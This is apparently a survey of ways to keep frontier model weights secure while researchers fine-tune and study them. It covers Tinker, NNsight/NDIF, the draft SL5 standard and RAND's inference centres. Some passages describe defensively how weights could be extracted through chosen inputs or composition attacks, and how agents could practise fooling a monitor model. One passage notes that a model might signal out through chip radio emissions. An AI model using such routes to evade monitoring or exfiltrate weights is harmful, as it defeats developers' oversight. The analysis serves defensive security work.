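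The service would also end unrecorded use of the model, because the developer could log every request. Redwood points out that without a log, a researcher or an AI agent could secretly practise tricking the model, which would help them get past the company's monitoring if it uses the same model to monitor activity.

All this depends on researchers being willing to use the service. Redwood expects them to be, because they have already been glad to let a central server run models for them and because Tinker lets them write their own training methods. The product page gives some support for this. Researchers at Stanford used Tinker with their own method to train a model whose written reasoning better reveals what influenced its answers, which raised a monitor's accuracy from 68.2% to 83.5%.

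Another example suggests a limit on what users can do through Tinker. Researchers at MIT used it to prototype a method in which a model learns from its own answers, guided by a "teacher" version that has seen an expert's demonstration. Tinker's published recipe for the method compares only the most likely tokens, while the original compares the whole vocabulary. The recipe also keeps the teacher fixed, while the original updates it using a running average of the weights. Both simplifications look like consequences of the interface, which has no function for averaging two sets of weights and would need a great many numbers to describe the whole vocabulary. They may not matter much for most purposes, but someone with direct access to the weights wouldn't have to make them.

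Some research doesn't fit the interface. Redwood argues that researchers working on making models run faster, on training from scratch or on new optimisers can usually use small models or early, less capable checkpoints, which are less dangerous if stolen. The main exception is interpretability, since Tinker has no function for reading activations. Redwood would count the switch to an interface as a success even if a minority of researchers still needed direct access to the weights, because the security team could watch them more closely.

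Developers may already have much of the software. Thinking Machines' *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes Tinker as the same kind of interface that leading AI companies use internally. If so, the hard part may be stopping researchers from loading the weights into their own scripts. A training service improves security only if that access is removed, and companies with an internal service may not have removed it. A developer without such a service could start from *TuFT*, an open-source project that lets many users fine-tune models on shared machines through Tinker's client software.

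### Delay and computing cost

Thinking Machines' *Under the Hood* explains that a pool of machines works in fixed cycles, handling many users' adapters in each one. A simple script calls `forward_backward` and waits for the result, by which time the second cycle has already started. Its `optim_step` has to run in the third, so one training step takes three cycles. If the script sends both calls together, the step takes one cycle, and if it also sends the next batch early, the machines never wait for it. These changes take only a few lines of code.

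The remaining delay comes mostly from sharing the service with other users. A small batch takes as long as a large one, and a request that normally takes a minute can take much longer when the service is busy. Inside a company, the scripts and the server could be in the same data centre, but requests would still queue. The delay should bother researchers who check each result before trying the next thing more than those who leave long runs going overnight.

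Tinker needs to return very little data. A log probability takes about four bytes, whereas RAND's backpropagation function would return about 14 kilobytes of gradients per token for a model like K3. The SL4 output limit that would let RAND's function process about five million tokens a year would let Tinker's process nearly 20 billion. Generated text would use some of that allowance, but fine-tuning under a strict output limit still looks practical with Tinker's design but not with RAND's.

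Redwood isn't sure whether a service like this uses more computing power than ordinary scripts, but LoRA itself saves some. For an *n* × *n* weight matrix, full fine-tuning takes about 3*n*² multiplications per token: *n*² to run the model, *n*² to carry the gradients back and *n*² to find the gradients of the weights. LoRA skips the last *n*² and adds 6*nr* for the adapter. With *n* at 4,096 and *r* at 32, it needs 68% as many multiplications as full fine-tuning. Sharing the service also saves computing power, because one user's training can run during gaps in another's.

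Custom losses reduce this benefit. They need 1.5 times as much computation as standard ones, because the server runs the model an extra time, and they can take up to three times as long. The server-side option presumably exists for this reason. Redwood expects developers to work harder on computing efficiency as AI takes over more of their research, so even a small waste could become a reason to bypass the service.

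The interface doesn't depend on LoRA. Together AI's *API Reference* lists nearly the same calls for a training server that can also train all of a model's weights, and Fireworks AI offers both LoRA and full fine-tuning in a service compatible with Tinker. A researcher who needs full fine-tuning could therefore work without direct access to the weights, but her run would need its own copy of the model and would lose most of the savings from sharing one.

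### Open weights and downloads

As with Petals, Tinker's record provides little evidence about whether the design can protect a secret model, since most of the weights it serves are free to download. During Tinker's first year, Thinking Machines added role-based access, an audit log and private network connections, mainly to protect customers' data rather than to keep a model from customers.

Users can also export and download a trained adapter, as Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints* describes. They can then attach it to their own copy of the base model, or add BA to W to get an ordinary model that runs anywhere. An internal service would have no reason to hand out the merged model. The adapter alone is much less dangerous because it doesn't work without W, but someone could infer a good deal about the architecture from the sizes of its tables, and the numbers in them depend on the activations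 and gradients that produced them. It would be safer to keep adapters on the server too, and the researcher would lose little as long as she can sample from them there.

Thinking Machines did roughly this in November 2026. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced the company's own new model, with 594 billion weights, which customers could fine-tune and sample on Tinker while the weights were still closed. They couldn't download checkpoints until the company released the weights, which it planned to do the following week, after outside safety testing. So the same service can work with a model whose weights are secret. This wasn't much of a security test, though, because a thief would have had little reason to steal weights that were about to be released.

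### What the service leaves exposed

A researcher who can't copy the model can still distil it by training another model on its outputs, as customers can, though the developer would at least have a log of her requests. Users might also train harmful behaviour into a model without the service's monitors noticing, and Redwood considers it unclear whether anyone can prevent or detect this.

Research ideas are harder to protect than the weights because they can leak through low-bandwidth channels such as conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so a stolen idea can be very valuable. The experts they consulted rated spying through people and exploiting weaknesses in staff and procedures as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers.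 The main defence they propose is to divide up knowledge so that few people know everything.

An internal Tinker would help with this a little, because researchers would no longer need to see the model's architecture. But Redwood thinks architecture changes account for only a minority of algorithmic progress since the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Much of the rest concerns how to train, and with Tinker the loss function, grader, data and settings are all in the researcher's own script. A script is only a few kilobytes, so an output limit meant for weights wouldn't stop someone from copying it out. Older fine-tuning services keep the training algorithm on the server, where users can't read it. Tinker gives researchers more freedom by letting them write the algorithm themselves, but this also means they can copy it.

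## Studying a model's internals remotely: NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric

Interpretability researchers need to read and overwrite a model's activations, and neither Tinker nor RAND's interface A has a function for that. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) has many such functions. It is a free research service that Northeastern University developed with money from the US National Science Foundation. Researchers write their experiments with NNsight, an open-source package from the same group, and NDIF runs them on large open-weight models. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes how the two work together.

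### An experiment as a graph of operations

Suppose a researcher wants to know where in a model the fact that the Louvre is in Paris comes into play. A standard method, *activation patching*, copies activations from one run of the model into another to see which of them change the answer. One of Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' examples gives Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, two unfinished sentences, one about the city where the Colosseum stands and one about the Louvre. At layer 5, the experiment replaces the activations for the end of the word "Louvre" with those for the end of "Colosseum". With simplified names, the code looks like this:

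```
with model.trace([colosseum, louvre], remote=True):
    layer5[louvre_word] = layer5[colosseum_word]
    logits = model.output.save()
```

It runs in five steps:

1. The researcher's computer downloads an outline of the model, which gives the names and sizes of its parts but contains no weights. Her code can therefore refer to layer 5 before there are any numbers in it.
2. NNsight doesn't carry out the second line of code. It records that the server should read one set of activations and write it over another. These records make up the *intervention graph*, a map of operations and the values that pass between them.
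3. NNsight turns the graph into text and sends it to NDIF, which already has the model in memory.
4. The server runs both sentences. At layer 5 it makes the copy, and the later layers compute with the altered numbers.
5. The server deletes each intermediate value once nothing else in the graph needs it. It sends back the logits, because the third line marks them for saving.

The model now completes the Louvre sentence with "Rome", so by layer 5 the activations at that one word seem to contain enough information to determine the city.

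Formally, the model's normal computation is a graph *C* = (*V*, *A*, *E*), where *V* is the set of values, *A* the set of operations and *E* the arrows between them. An intervention adds a small graph *C*′ = (*V*′, *A*′, *E*′) of the researcher's own operations and joins it to the model with two kinds of arrow. A *getter* carries a value from *V* to an operation in *A*′, and a *setter* carries a value from *V*′ back to an operation in *A*. The example has a getter and a setter at layer 5 and another getter at the output. The combined graph can't contain a loop, so an edit can't use a value that depends on that edit.

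Running the graph in step with the model allows experiments that are impossible on activations downloaded afterwards. For example, *OrigaMI* (2026), a paper on another system for this kind of work, mentions a method that checks the activations at one layer and, if they meet a condition, adds a pattern at a later layer during the same run to make the model refuse.

NNsight builds on PyTorch, the toolkit most researchers use to write their models, and supports all 217 of PyTorch's basic operations on arrays of numbers. A researcher can read and change gradients, or put a whole training loop into one request. When a request trains a LoRA adapter, the server creates the adapter's weights, updates them over many passes and sends back the result.

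### Which models researchers study

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues wanted to make the largest models easier to study, because most interpretability research had studied much weaker ones. They started with the 411 works cited in a 2024 review of the field and kept the 184 papers from 2019 or later that experimented on open-weight transformers. For each paper, they recorded the largest model it studied and that model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing gets about 25%.

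Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40%, although open models scoring over 70% were released during that period. In 2019 and 2020, the median openly released model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the research papers. By 2024, it was 10.3 times as large.

The survey is limited because all its papers come from one review's reference list, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues had to estimate scores for some older models from their size. Better access would help only researchers who wanted a bigger model, and the survey doesn't show how many did and how many chose a small one because it is easier to understand.

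Cost and engineering are certainly part of the explanation. A model with 530 billion weights needs about a terabyte of chip memory, spread over several machines, and researchers have to make their experiments work across all of them. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) still describes interpretability as least feasible on the models where it is most needed, and the tool it introduces handles models of up to 70 billion weights. Companies with enough computing power can study much larger models, and the interpretability company Goodfire has studied one with a trillion weights.

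### The cost of working remotely

To measure speed, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues patched activations in OPT, a family of open models in many sizes, using a batch of 32 test sentences. They did this once on a machine that the researcher had to herself and once through NDIF. The times are in seconds:

| Weights in the model | Loading, own machine | Loading, NDIF | Patching, own machine | Patching, NDIF |
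|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| 2.7 billion | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| 13 billion | 6.0 | 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| 66 billion | 23.7 | 0.4 | 1.89 | 2.74 |

The paper concludes that NDIF saves time for models with three billion weights or more. This is true only if loading time is included, because the patching itself was slower through NDIF at every size. A researcher with her own machine can load the model once and then run as many experiments as she likes. For the largest OPT model, she would make up the loading time after about 27 runs. For Llama 3.1 70B, which took 44 seconds to load and ran almost as fast remotely, she would need over 100 runs. More importantly, an NDIF user doesn't need a machine that can run the model.

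NDIF and Petals, the volunteer-run network, took about the same time to run a model normally, but NDIF was much faster at patching activations because it made the edit on the server. Petals users have to download an activation, edit it and send it back.

These tests don't show what happens when the service is busy. In a separate test with up to 100 simulated users, the typical wait rose roughly in line with the number of users because NDIF handled requests one at a time. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues planned to let several users share a single run.

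In a German pilot described in *eDIF*, Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025) installed NDIF's software on a server with eight chips and gave 16 interpretability researchers from seven European countries remote access for about six weeks. Use rose to more than 700 requests in one day, and the researchers rated ease of use at 4.2 out of 5. They complained that activation data took a long time to download, and models sometimes froze. The result is encouraging, though Heithoff and colleagues had picked people whose experiments suited the hardware.

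### The service in 2026

According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the service runs on Delta, a publicly funded computing cluster in Illinois, and is open to researchers who have a US affiliation or a collaborator with one. People who don't write code can use a web application called Workbench.

In April 2026, NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* featured Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the older GPT-J and an image generator, FLUX.1-Schnell. NDIF also offered to load other open models, including checkpoints, on demand. A copy of its front page from June lists the 8-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.1 as "hot", and Llama 3.1 405B and the 671-billion-weight DeepSeek R1 as "warm". Presumably the hot models are already in memory and the warm ones take a while to load.

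DeepSeek R1 is less than a quarter of the size of Moonshot AI's K3, and R1 and the Llama models had all been out for well over a year by then. NDIF has made large models much easier to study, but the ones it hosts lag behind the best open models. Loading models on demand could narrow the gap if the cluster has enough spare memory.

The software has changed faster. The package's download page, *nnsight*, lists version 0.8.4, dated 23 November 2026, which also works with vLLM, a program for running models. In spring 2026, the developers of a rival tool, *vLLM-Lens*, found that their tool extracted activations from models running in vLLM 10.6 times as fast as NNsight 0.6.3. They had tuned their tool on the cluster they used for the test, and they expected NNsight's next version to be about as fast on a single machine.

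### A copy is all a thief needs

All the models NDIF hosts have open weights, so its safeguards mainly keep users from interfering with each other's work, and none of them detect attempts to steal a model. An experiment can't permanently change the shared model, and users can use a model only if its provider has authorised them on Hugging Face, the site where most open weights are published. NNsight can also check an experiment for mistakes before it runs, by passing dummy data through it to see whether the sizes match.

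Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues explain that users can't access the model's parameters directly and work with a copy of them instead. This is sensible for a shared service because it keeps users from damaging the original, but it wouldn't protect a secret model, since a thief only wants a copy. The same researchers' web page for the project lists parameters, activations and gradients as things NNsight gives access to, without distinguishing between local and remote use.

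Even if a developer blocked every request to read a parameter, users could still work out the weights from the activations. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B contains a table of weights that turns 14,336 numbers into 4,096, and NNsight lets users set those 14,336 inputs. Another example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues sets three of them to 10 at one layer, after which the model completes "The truth is the" with "lie".

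Someone who set one input to 1 and all the others to 0 would get back 4,096 of the table's weights, just as two queries revealed all six weights in the toy layer. Each token in a prompt can have its own inputs, so a prompt of 14,336 tokens could return the entire table of 59 million weights in a single run. Honest researchers routinely use every operation involved. However, an output limit could catch the extraction, because the table would take up 117 megabytes at two bytes per weight.

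### Few operations, but still user code

People who have considered using something like NNsight for secret models disagree about how risky the submitted code would be. Optimists think experiments on activations need only a few simple operations, such as reading, adding and multiplying. The server receives a graph instead of a program and can reject anything that isn't a recognised PyTorch operation. Some NNsight engineers have reportedly thought this leaves little room for malicious code.

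The case for caution is that even a restricted graph exposes much more to an attacker than Tinker's basic training calls, which run no user code on the machine that holds the weights. A mistake in how the server reads the graph, or in any one of hundreds of operations, might let an attacker run any code they liked. A security team could plausibly decide that the research isn't worth the risk.

PySyft, a similar system that runs users' code on a remote server, lets the server's owner approve the code first. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-31220*, a 2026 security notice, reports that older versions didn't check the code for dangerous operations and ran approved code without proper isolation, so an attacker could take over the whole server. Even approved code should therefore run in a *sandbox*, a closed-off environment where a program can do little harm.

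The optimistic view also depends on the server accepting only a graph. The November 2026 page for *nnsight* doesn't mention a graph. According to that page, researchers write ordinary Python, which the package runs in step with the model. If NDIF's server now executes that Python, the sandbox has to provide most of the protection that the short list of operations provided before.

Anthropic's internal system, Garçon, dates from 2021 and lets researchers inspect large models on a remote cluster, so a developer with secret weights has had remote interpretability for years. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that Garçon runs arbitrary code, so users can't safely share one model and each needs a separate copy in memory. Unless something limits what leaves the cluster, these users also have raw access to the weights, even though they work remotely.

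A developer could instead offer a fixed set of functions. *vLLM-lens* has built-in functions for recording activations and for *steering*, which means adding a pattern to the activations to push the model's behaviour in some direction. Anyone who wants a new kind of edit has to change the tool's source code. This is inconvenient for an academic, but inside a company it would mean that each new function goes through a security review, as RAND's interface A requires. Some researchers think most interpretability work on leading models would be possible with little more than recording activations between layers and adding to them, in which case the set of functions could be quite small.

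### What NDIF would have to give up

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that NDIF gives no access to closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude, but consider it technically feasible for companies to adopt their approach while keeping the weights secret. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024), a memo by one of the system's creators, suggests using contracts to forbid users from extracting weights and limiting how much data the service sends out. It adds that a neutral organisation could run the service for developers who don't trust each other.

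Several things that NDIF's users now take for granted would also have to go:

- **Access to parameters.** Users could no longer read or copy them, and no value that simply repeats them could leave the server.
- **Free choice of inputs to a single table of weights.** The service could restrict edits to the points between layers. What a user writes there passes through a whole layer before anyone can read it again, which should make the weights harder to work out.
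- **Running parts of the model out of order.** Researchers do this for the *logit lens*, which sends the activations of a middle layer straight to the last one to see which token the model is leaning towards. It was one of the two most popular methods in the German pilot, so a developer would probably want to offer it as a ready-made function that accepts only activations from real text.
- **Unlimited saving.** Any limit would also have to cover logs and error messages. NNsight can report values while an experiment is running, and a thief could use those reports as easily as the final result.
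- **The public outline of the model.** A researcher has to know which layers exist in order to name them, but their names and sizes give away much of the architecture. Neutral labels such as "output of layer 5" would hide some of it.

Even then, users would see far more of the model than Tinker's customers do, so most of the protection would have to come from the output limit. Bau proposes setting the limit so low relative to the model's size that stealing the model would take the combined bandwidth of all users for months or years. This works only if honest researchers need to download very little.

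### A million activations take up 20 gigabytes

At present, they often download a lot. A common project is to train a *probe*, a simple formula that estimates from a model's activations whether, say, its reply is flattering. Training one might take a million activations from a layer with a width of 10,000, which means that each activation is a list of 10,000 numbers. At two bytes per number, that comes to

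1,000,000 × 10,000 × 2 bytes = 20 gigabytes.

Training a *sparse autoencoder* takes far more data. This second, smaller network translates each activation into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of the features match an idea that a person would recognise. Researchers commonly train one on 500 million activations or more. At the same width, 500 million activations take up 10 terabytes, more than six times the size of K3's files.

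To train a sparse autoencoder on Kimi K2 Thinking, the trillion-weight model, Goodfire recorded one layer's activations for three billion tokens (*Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*). The compressed activations filled about 33 terabytes, about 66 times the space the model would take up at four bits per weight. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110,000 terabytes to produce Gemma Scope 2, a set of interpretability tools for models with at most 27 billion weights.

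No output limit can allow downloads like these and still protect the weights. A limit high enough for Goodfire's data would also let someone download the whole model dozens of times. Under RAND's quota of one gigabyte a month, the probe's 20 gigabytes would take 20 months to download, and the autoencoder's 10 terabytes would take more than 800 years.

The analysis therefore has to run beside the model, as with RAND's interface B, and only its results can leave. This works very well for a probe, which has one number for each of the 10,000 in an activation. At 20 kilobytes, it is a millionth the size of the data that went into it. A sparse autoencoder with 100,000 features is much larger. It has two tables of 100,000 × 10,000 numbers, or four gigabytes at two bytes per number, so it would have to stay on the server too. The researcher would take away a description of the features that interest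 her, with a few examples of text that activates each one.

Goodfire's set-up suggests that developers could provide this. Goodfire added activation recording to an existing high-speed program for running models, and ten machines with eight chips each could process the three billion tokens in about six hours. It then used the autoencoder to steer the model while the model was reasoning. But Goodfire had the weights and didn't have to protect them from its own staff.

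But moving the analysis to the server brings back the problem of user code, because training an autoencoder takes a much longer program than copying one activation over another. A developer could split the work between two machines. One would hold the weights and run a few reviewed functions for reading and changing activations. The other, inside the same protected network but without the weights, would store the recorded activations and let researchers run any code on them.

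This would suit probes and autoencoders, which learn from recorded activations. It would be slower for experiments in which the researcher's code computes what to change while the model runs, since the activations would have to travel to the second machine and back each time. The output limit would also have to cover the second machine, where someone could reconstruct weights from activations and compress them before trying to send them out.

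## Research inside a sealed network: the draft Security Level 5 standard

Sealing off the researchers' whole network, with the weights in a smaller zone inside it, is one way to keep the weights from leaking out through recorded activations and analysis tools. Version 0.1 of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) proposes this design for SL5, the level that RAND considered out of reach in 2024.

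The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that started in March 2025 at the Institute for Security and Technology in the United States. A small core team works with about 100 technical specialists from AI companies, government and data centre operators, and a separate group of security leaders advises it. The draft's acknowledgements list OpenAI's head of information security, Anthropic's deputy head of information security and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, though none necessarily endorses the whole draft.

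The Task Force wants AI developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. (*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the SL5 Task Force's page about the project, gives three to six months.) Version 0.1 therefore concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and leaves much of the rest to later versions. It is written as additions to a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST (2026) gave Thiergart a slot at its July workshop on AI data centres, in the same session as a talk on a RAND standard for SL3, which is some sign of interest but far from adoption.

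Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft standard to defend against an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion. They intend it mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research. They expect such a company to earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, which makes it easier for the company to accept a network that no customer can reach.

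### Two zones

The outer zone, called the SL5 Network, has no connection to any outside network. It can still cover several sites, including a city office and data centres elsewhere, joined by encrypted links. Each link runs through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. A researcher therefore doesn't have to travel to the weights, as she would with RAND's isolated room. This matters because it would be extremely hard to get all the leading engineers to move to a data centre in the desert, as Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a talk she gave while the Task Force was starting work.

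The outer zone contains the *weight enclaves*. These hold the "covered models", which the developer has decided need SL5 protection, and every system that has to work directly on their weights.

| | SL5 Network | Weight enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Lower-risk models | Covered models |
| Code | Experiments may run in confined environments before full human review | Only code that reviewers have tested and signed |
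| Location | Several sites | One building each |
| Connections | Encrypted links between sites, none to the outside | A capped outgoing link to the SL5 Network, none to other enclaves |

The cap is meant to protect the weights. It wouldn't stop someone from taking out a secret training method, which Thiergart points out may be only a couple of lines of code. The outer seal at least keeps people from sending the method over the internet, though they can still remember it.

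### One experiment from start to finish

Suppose the researcher who studies flattery wants to train a probe that spots it in a covered model's activations. Put together, the draft's controls would take her through these steps:

1. She works at a terminal in a secure room, which has two interlocking doors at the entrance and allows no wireless devices.
2. Her customer-service transcripts come from outside, so they wait in a separate staging area while software screens them for content designed to corrupt or manipulate a model. People look at whatever the software flags.
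3. She writes her script and gets it working on a lower-risk model in the SL5 Network.
4. Reviewers test the script and sign it cryptographically.
5. The script enters the enclave, where the AI chips check the signature and refuse to run anything unsigned.
6. The covered model reads the transcripts. The script records a million activations and trains the probe on them, all inside the enclave.
7. The finished probe, about 20 kilobytes, leaves through the capped link with a score for its accuracy. The activations stay behind.

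As a general rule, Thiergart and colleagues recommend the approach used in the last two steps, which is to keep systems that handle a lot of data inside the enclave and let only small results, such as totals or extracts, cross its boundary.

### Why the cap holds when detection fails

A cap on the link can slow a theft that monitoring software doesn't detect, because it slows all data equally, including a piece of the model disguised as a graph. Hardware sets the cap, as with RAND's SL4 limit, so an intruder who takes over the software can't raise it. Thiergart and colleagues also want monitoring, including for messages hidden in ordinary output, but they intend the cap to limit the loss even if all the monitoring fails.

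They don't set a figure. Each developer would choose one from the size of its model and the length of time for which it wants to keep a thief waiting, and the draft lists the right thresholds as an open question. To get an idea of the scale, suppose Moonshot AI's K3 were secret, and its developer wanted a thief to need ten years to take even a tenth of its 1.56 terabytes of files. The calculation is

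156 gigabytes ÷ 10 years = 15.6 gigabytes a year, or about 500 bytes a second.

At that speed, if nobody else was using the link, the researcher's probe would take 40 seconds to send out of the network. Her million activations, at 20 gigabytes, would take about 15 months.

All this assumes that covered models are much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave. That seems safe for a probe but less so for automated research, the use Thiergart and colleagues care about most. In their design, the covered model writes experiments inside the enclave and the experiments run outside it, so the model's text has to cross the boundary. At about 17 bits per token, the cap of 500 bytes a second allows about 235 tokens a second. A thousand copies of the model, each writing 50 tokens a second continuously, would produce about 3.4 terabytes a year, which is twice the size of K3's files and more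 than 200 times what the cap allows. Compressing the text to a tenth of its size, as Rinberg and colleagues did with chatbot conversations, would still leave more than 20 times the allowed amount.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest two ways to send less data out of the enclave. The enclave could strip out the model's reasoning and release only its answers, or the covered model could send out a high-level plan for weaker models to carry out. The first should help a great deal, since reasoning often makes up most of what a model writes. The drawback of the second is that weaker models would do the detailed work. If the outputs are still too large compared with the weights, the draft calls for other controls in place of the cap, but doesn't specify them.

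A cap also protects only the route it covers. Data too large to send over the link has to travel between enclaves on encrypted, guarded drives. This makes it hard to train one model across several sites, though the draft suggests that gradients could be carried between them once a day. Chips also emit radio signals, which an attacker could pick up and an advanced model might learn to use to send messages. The racks in an enclave must therefore have shielding that reduces the power of these signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion.

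A thief who got weights through the link would still be inside the SL5 Network, which has no connection to the outside. This is an advantage over RAND's output limits, because data that gets past them may already be on an ordinary office network.

### A system can touch the weights when its user doesn't

The draft lists training, inference (running the model), fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability as operations that need direct access to the weights. These make up most of what researchers do with a model, so the list may seem to contradict the idea that most researchers can work without such access.

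But the list covers systems, not the people who use them. A chatbot's server reads billions of weights for every token without its customers reading any. Tinker users can change weights on its server by calling `optim_step`, without needing to see them. Similarly, the flattery researcher's script runs beside the weights while she sits at a terminal, possibly in another city. She doesn't have raw access, because reviewers decide what runs and the cap limits what comes back. The draft provides for this arrangement, since it calls for an enclave boundary that lets in code and requests but keeps the weights from leaving.

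The distinction holds only if reviewers understand the scripts they sign. Otherwise, a researcher can have a script do whatever she likes with the weights, and only the cap keeps her from getting a copy.

Some people would have more direct control. The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, with weight custodians at the top. Two people, at least one of them a custodian, would have to approve important operations on covered models, but each developer decides which operations are important. If a developer included routine fine-tuning runs, researchers would spend a lot of time waiting for custodians.

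The draft's rules for rooms also need revision. Every terminal on the SL5 Network has to be in a secure room, and only people with a custodian's clearance may be in one unescorted. A researcher who never handles weights would therefore need either that clearance or a custodian to escort her all day. Perhaps a later version will separate the rooms where researchers work from those where custodians handle weights. The current design reduces the number of people who can reach the weights much more than the number who need the strictest vetting.

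### Leaks from combined operations

Signing each piece of code isn't enough to protect the weights, because an attacker can combine individually harmless pieces to steal them. Thiergart and colleagues call this a *composition attack*. They worry that an attacker could carry it out by compromising the host, the ordinary computer that controls what an AI chip runs next.

Suppose the chip has signed code for three operations: copying numbers from one part of its memory to another, multiplying activations by weights, and sending out the contents of an output area. A normal run multiplies, copies the result to the output area, and sends it. A compromised host could use the same validly signed operations to skip the multiplication, copy the weights to the output area, and send them.

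The draft's first remedy is to have the chip's built-in software check the order of steps against a list of approved sequences and refuse any other, so a host couldn't go straight from copying weights to sending them. A 2024 research design called Ascend-CC works roughly like this and doesn't rely on the host's processor. The alternative is to merge the steps into one larger program, called a *fused kernel*, that reviewers have verified doesn't leak data, either alone or together with other programs. The host can start the program but can't rearrange the steps inside it. Developers could do this without waiting for chip makers, though the software would probably be harder to write.

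Both remedies suit routine work better than interpretability research. A chatbot performs much the same operations for every token, so reviewers can approve them once. A researcher who wants to overwrite an activation at layer 5 needs access to the middle of the computation, which a fused kernel removes. Someone would have to build that access into the program or approve a new sequence of operations for it. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether either remedy is feasible for training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability.

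Checking the order of operations would also not catch every leak. Someone who recovers weights through chosen inputs, as in the toy layer, uses the same operations in the same order as an honest researcher but with different numbers. To stop this, reviewers would have to restrict the inputs as well, or rely on the cap to make the theft too slow.

The chips are not ready either. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on a protected area in the host's processor to isolate memory and check code, and the commercial threat models leave out physical attacks. New protections must be designed into a chip before manufacturing starts, which is one reason the Task Force published so early. The more than 20 specialists and officials consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also see this as important unfinished work. Among security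 projects, they ranked protecting running models fourth in importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth.

### The price of approving code in advance

The draft forbids interactive coding in the enclaves. This is a serious restriction for interpretability, where researchers often need to run a few lines of code and look at a graph before they know what to try next. If each new script took one working day to approve, an investigation with 50 steps would involve ten weeks of waiting. The draft doesn't estimate how long approval would take, so the actual wait could be much shorter or much longer.

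To soften the restriction, the draft standard lets people and AI systems experiment quickly in the outer zone. That should be enough for finding bugs and testing many new methods. It helps less with behaviour that appears only in the strongest model. For example, researchers can test a probe for flattery on a weaker model, but if they want to know why the covered model has started hiding its mistakes, they may have no other model to experiment on.

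A more promising answer is to sign a tool instead of each experiment. Reviewers could approve a program that records activations, trains probes and adds patterns at any layer, and researchers could then choose the layer, the text and the strength of the pattern without further approval. Many of the 50 steps would then need no new code. However, it is hard to decide how flexible the tool should be. A tool that accepts any sequence of operations, as NNsight's graphs nearly do, is almost a programming language, so approving it would come close to approving everything anyone might write in it.

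The draft's rules also prevent the compromise of giving researchers a second machine, without weights, where they could run any code on recorded activations. The capped link would be too slow to supply activations to a machine outside the enclave, and a machine inside would fall under the ban on unsigned code and interactive work. A third zone between the two might solve this, with a fast link from the enclave and a cap on its own output. It would have to be nearly as secure as the enclave, but it would restore much of the freedom that interpretability researchers lose under the present design.

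AI reviewers might shorten the wait, especially since AI systems would be writing many of the scripts. But the draft warns that attackers may design code to fool AI-based review, and that current defences are too weak to stop sophisticated attackers. A developer would probably still want people to check anything that runs beside the weights.

Thiergart seems well aware of the general problem. In her 2025 talk, she said that the extreme separation of information typical of secret US programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. She also listed as an open question whether a developer could keep running models for users at all under SL5.

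### RAND's data centres for finished models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) also aims at SL5 but gives up much more flexibility. It proposes purpose-built sites that protect trained models and run them for users. Each site is divided into strictly separate parts connected by *data diodes*, which let data travel in only one direction. Engineers would keep features to a minimum and use mathematical proofs to check the most critical components.

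A diode on the way out keeps an attacker from sending commands back along the same path but, unlike a cap, doesn't by itself limit how much data leaves. A model has to return its answers somehow, so a site like this would still need to control the amount or content of its output.

RAND says developers could build these centres now with proven technology, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and trial projects. It accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for many other purposes.

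Most research falls under those other purposes. Someone with permission to use the model could still test its behaviour by asking it questions and studying the answers. But fixed software has no obvious place for a new training method or a new way of editing activations. The builders could initially include a function for recording activations, but a researcher who later wanted a different function would have to wait for a new version of the site's software, and perhaps for a new proof that it was safe.

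This makes the design suitable for a finished model but poorly suited to one still in development. The model's developer would need another place to train, fine-tune and study it before delivery, and a thief could steal the weights there. The inference centre can protect the model against SL5 attackers only if that other place is as secure and the developer leaves no copy behind with weaker protection.

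## What AI developers and the EU code have adopted

Anthropic and OpenAI have announced parts of these designs for the models whose weights they keep secret, though nothing as strict as a sealed network. Both companies require staff to get another person's approval before accessing the weights, and both restrict what can leave their research systems. Neither company states in its main security documents whether most of its researchers work through a mediated interface or run their own code in the same environment as the weights.

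### Anthropic: approval for each access

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections defined in its Responsible Scaling Policy. ASL-3 is separate from RAND's SL3, despite the similar name. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls, two of which directly affect researchers.

Under *two-party control*, an employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. An intruder therefore shouldn't be able to reach the weights with one employee's account alone.

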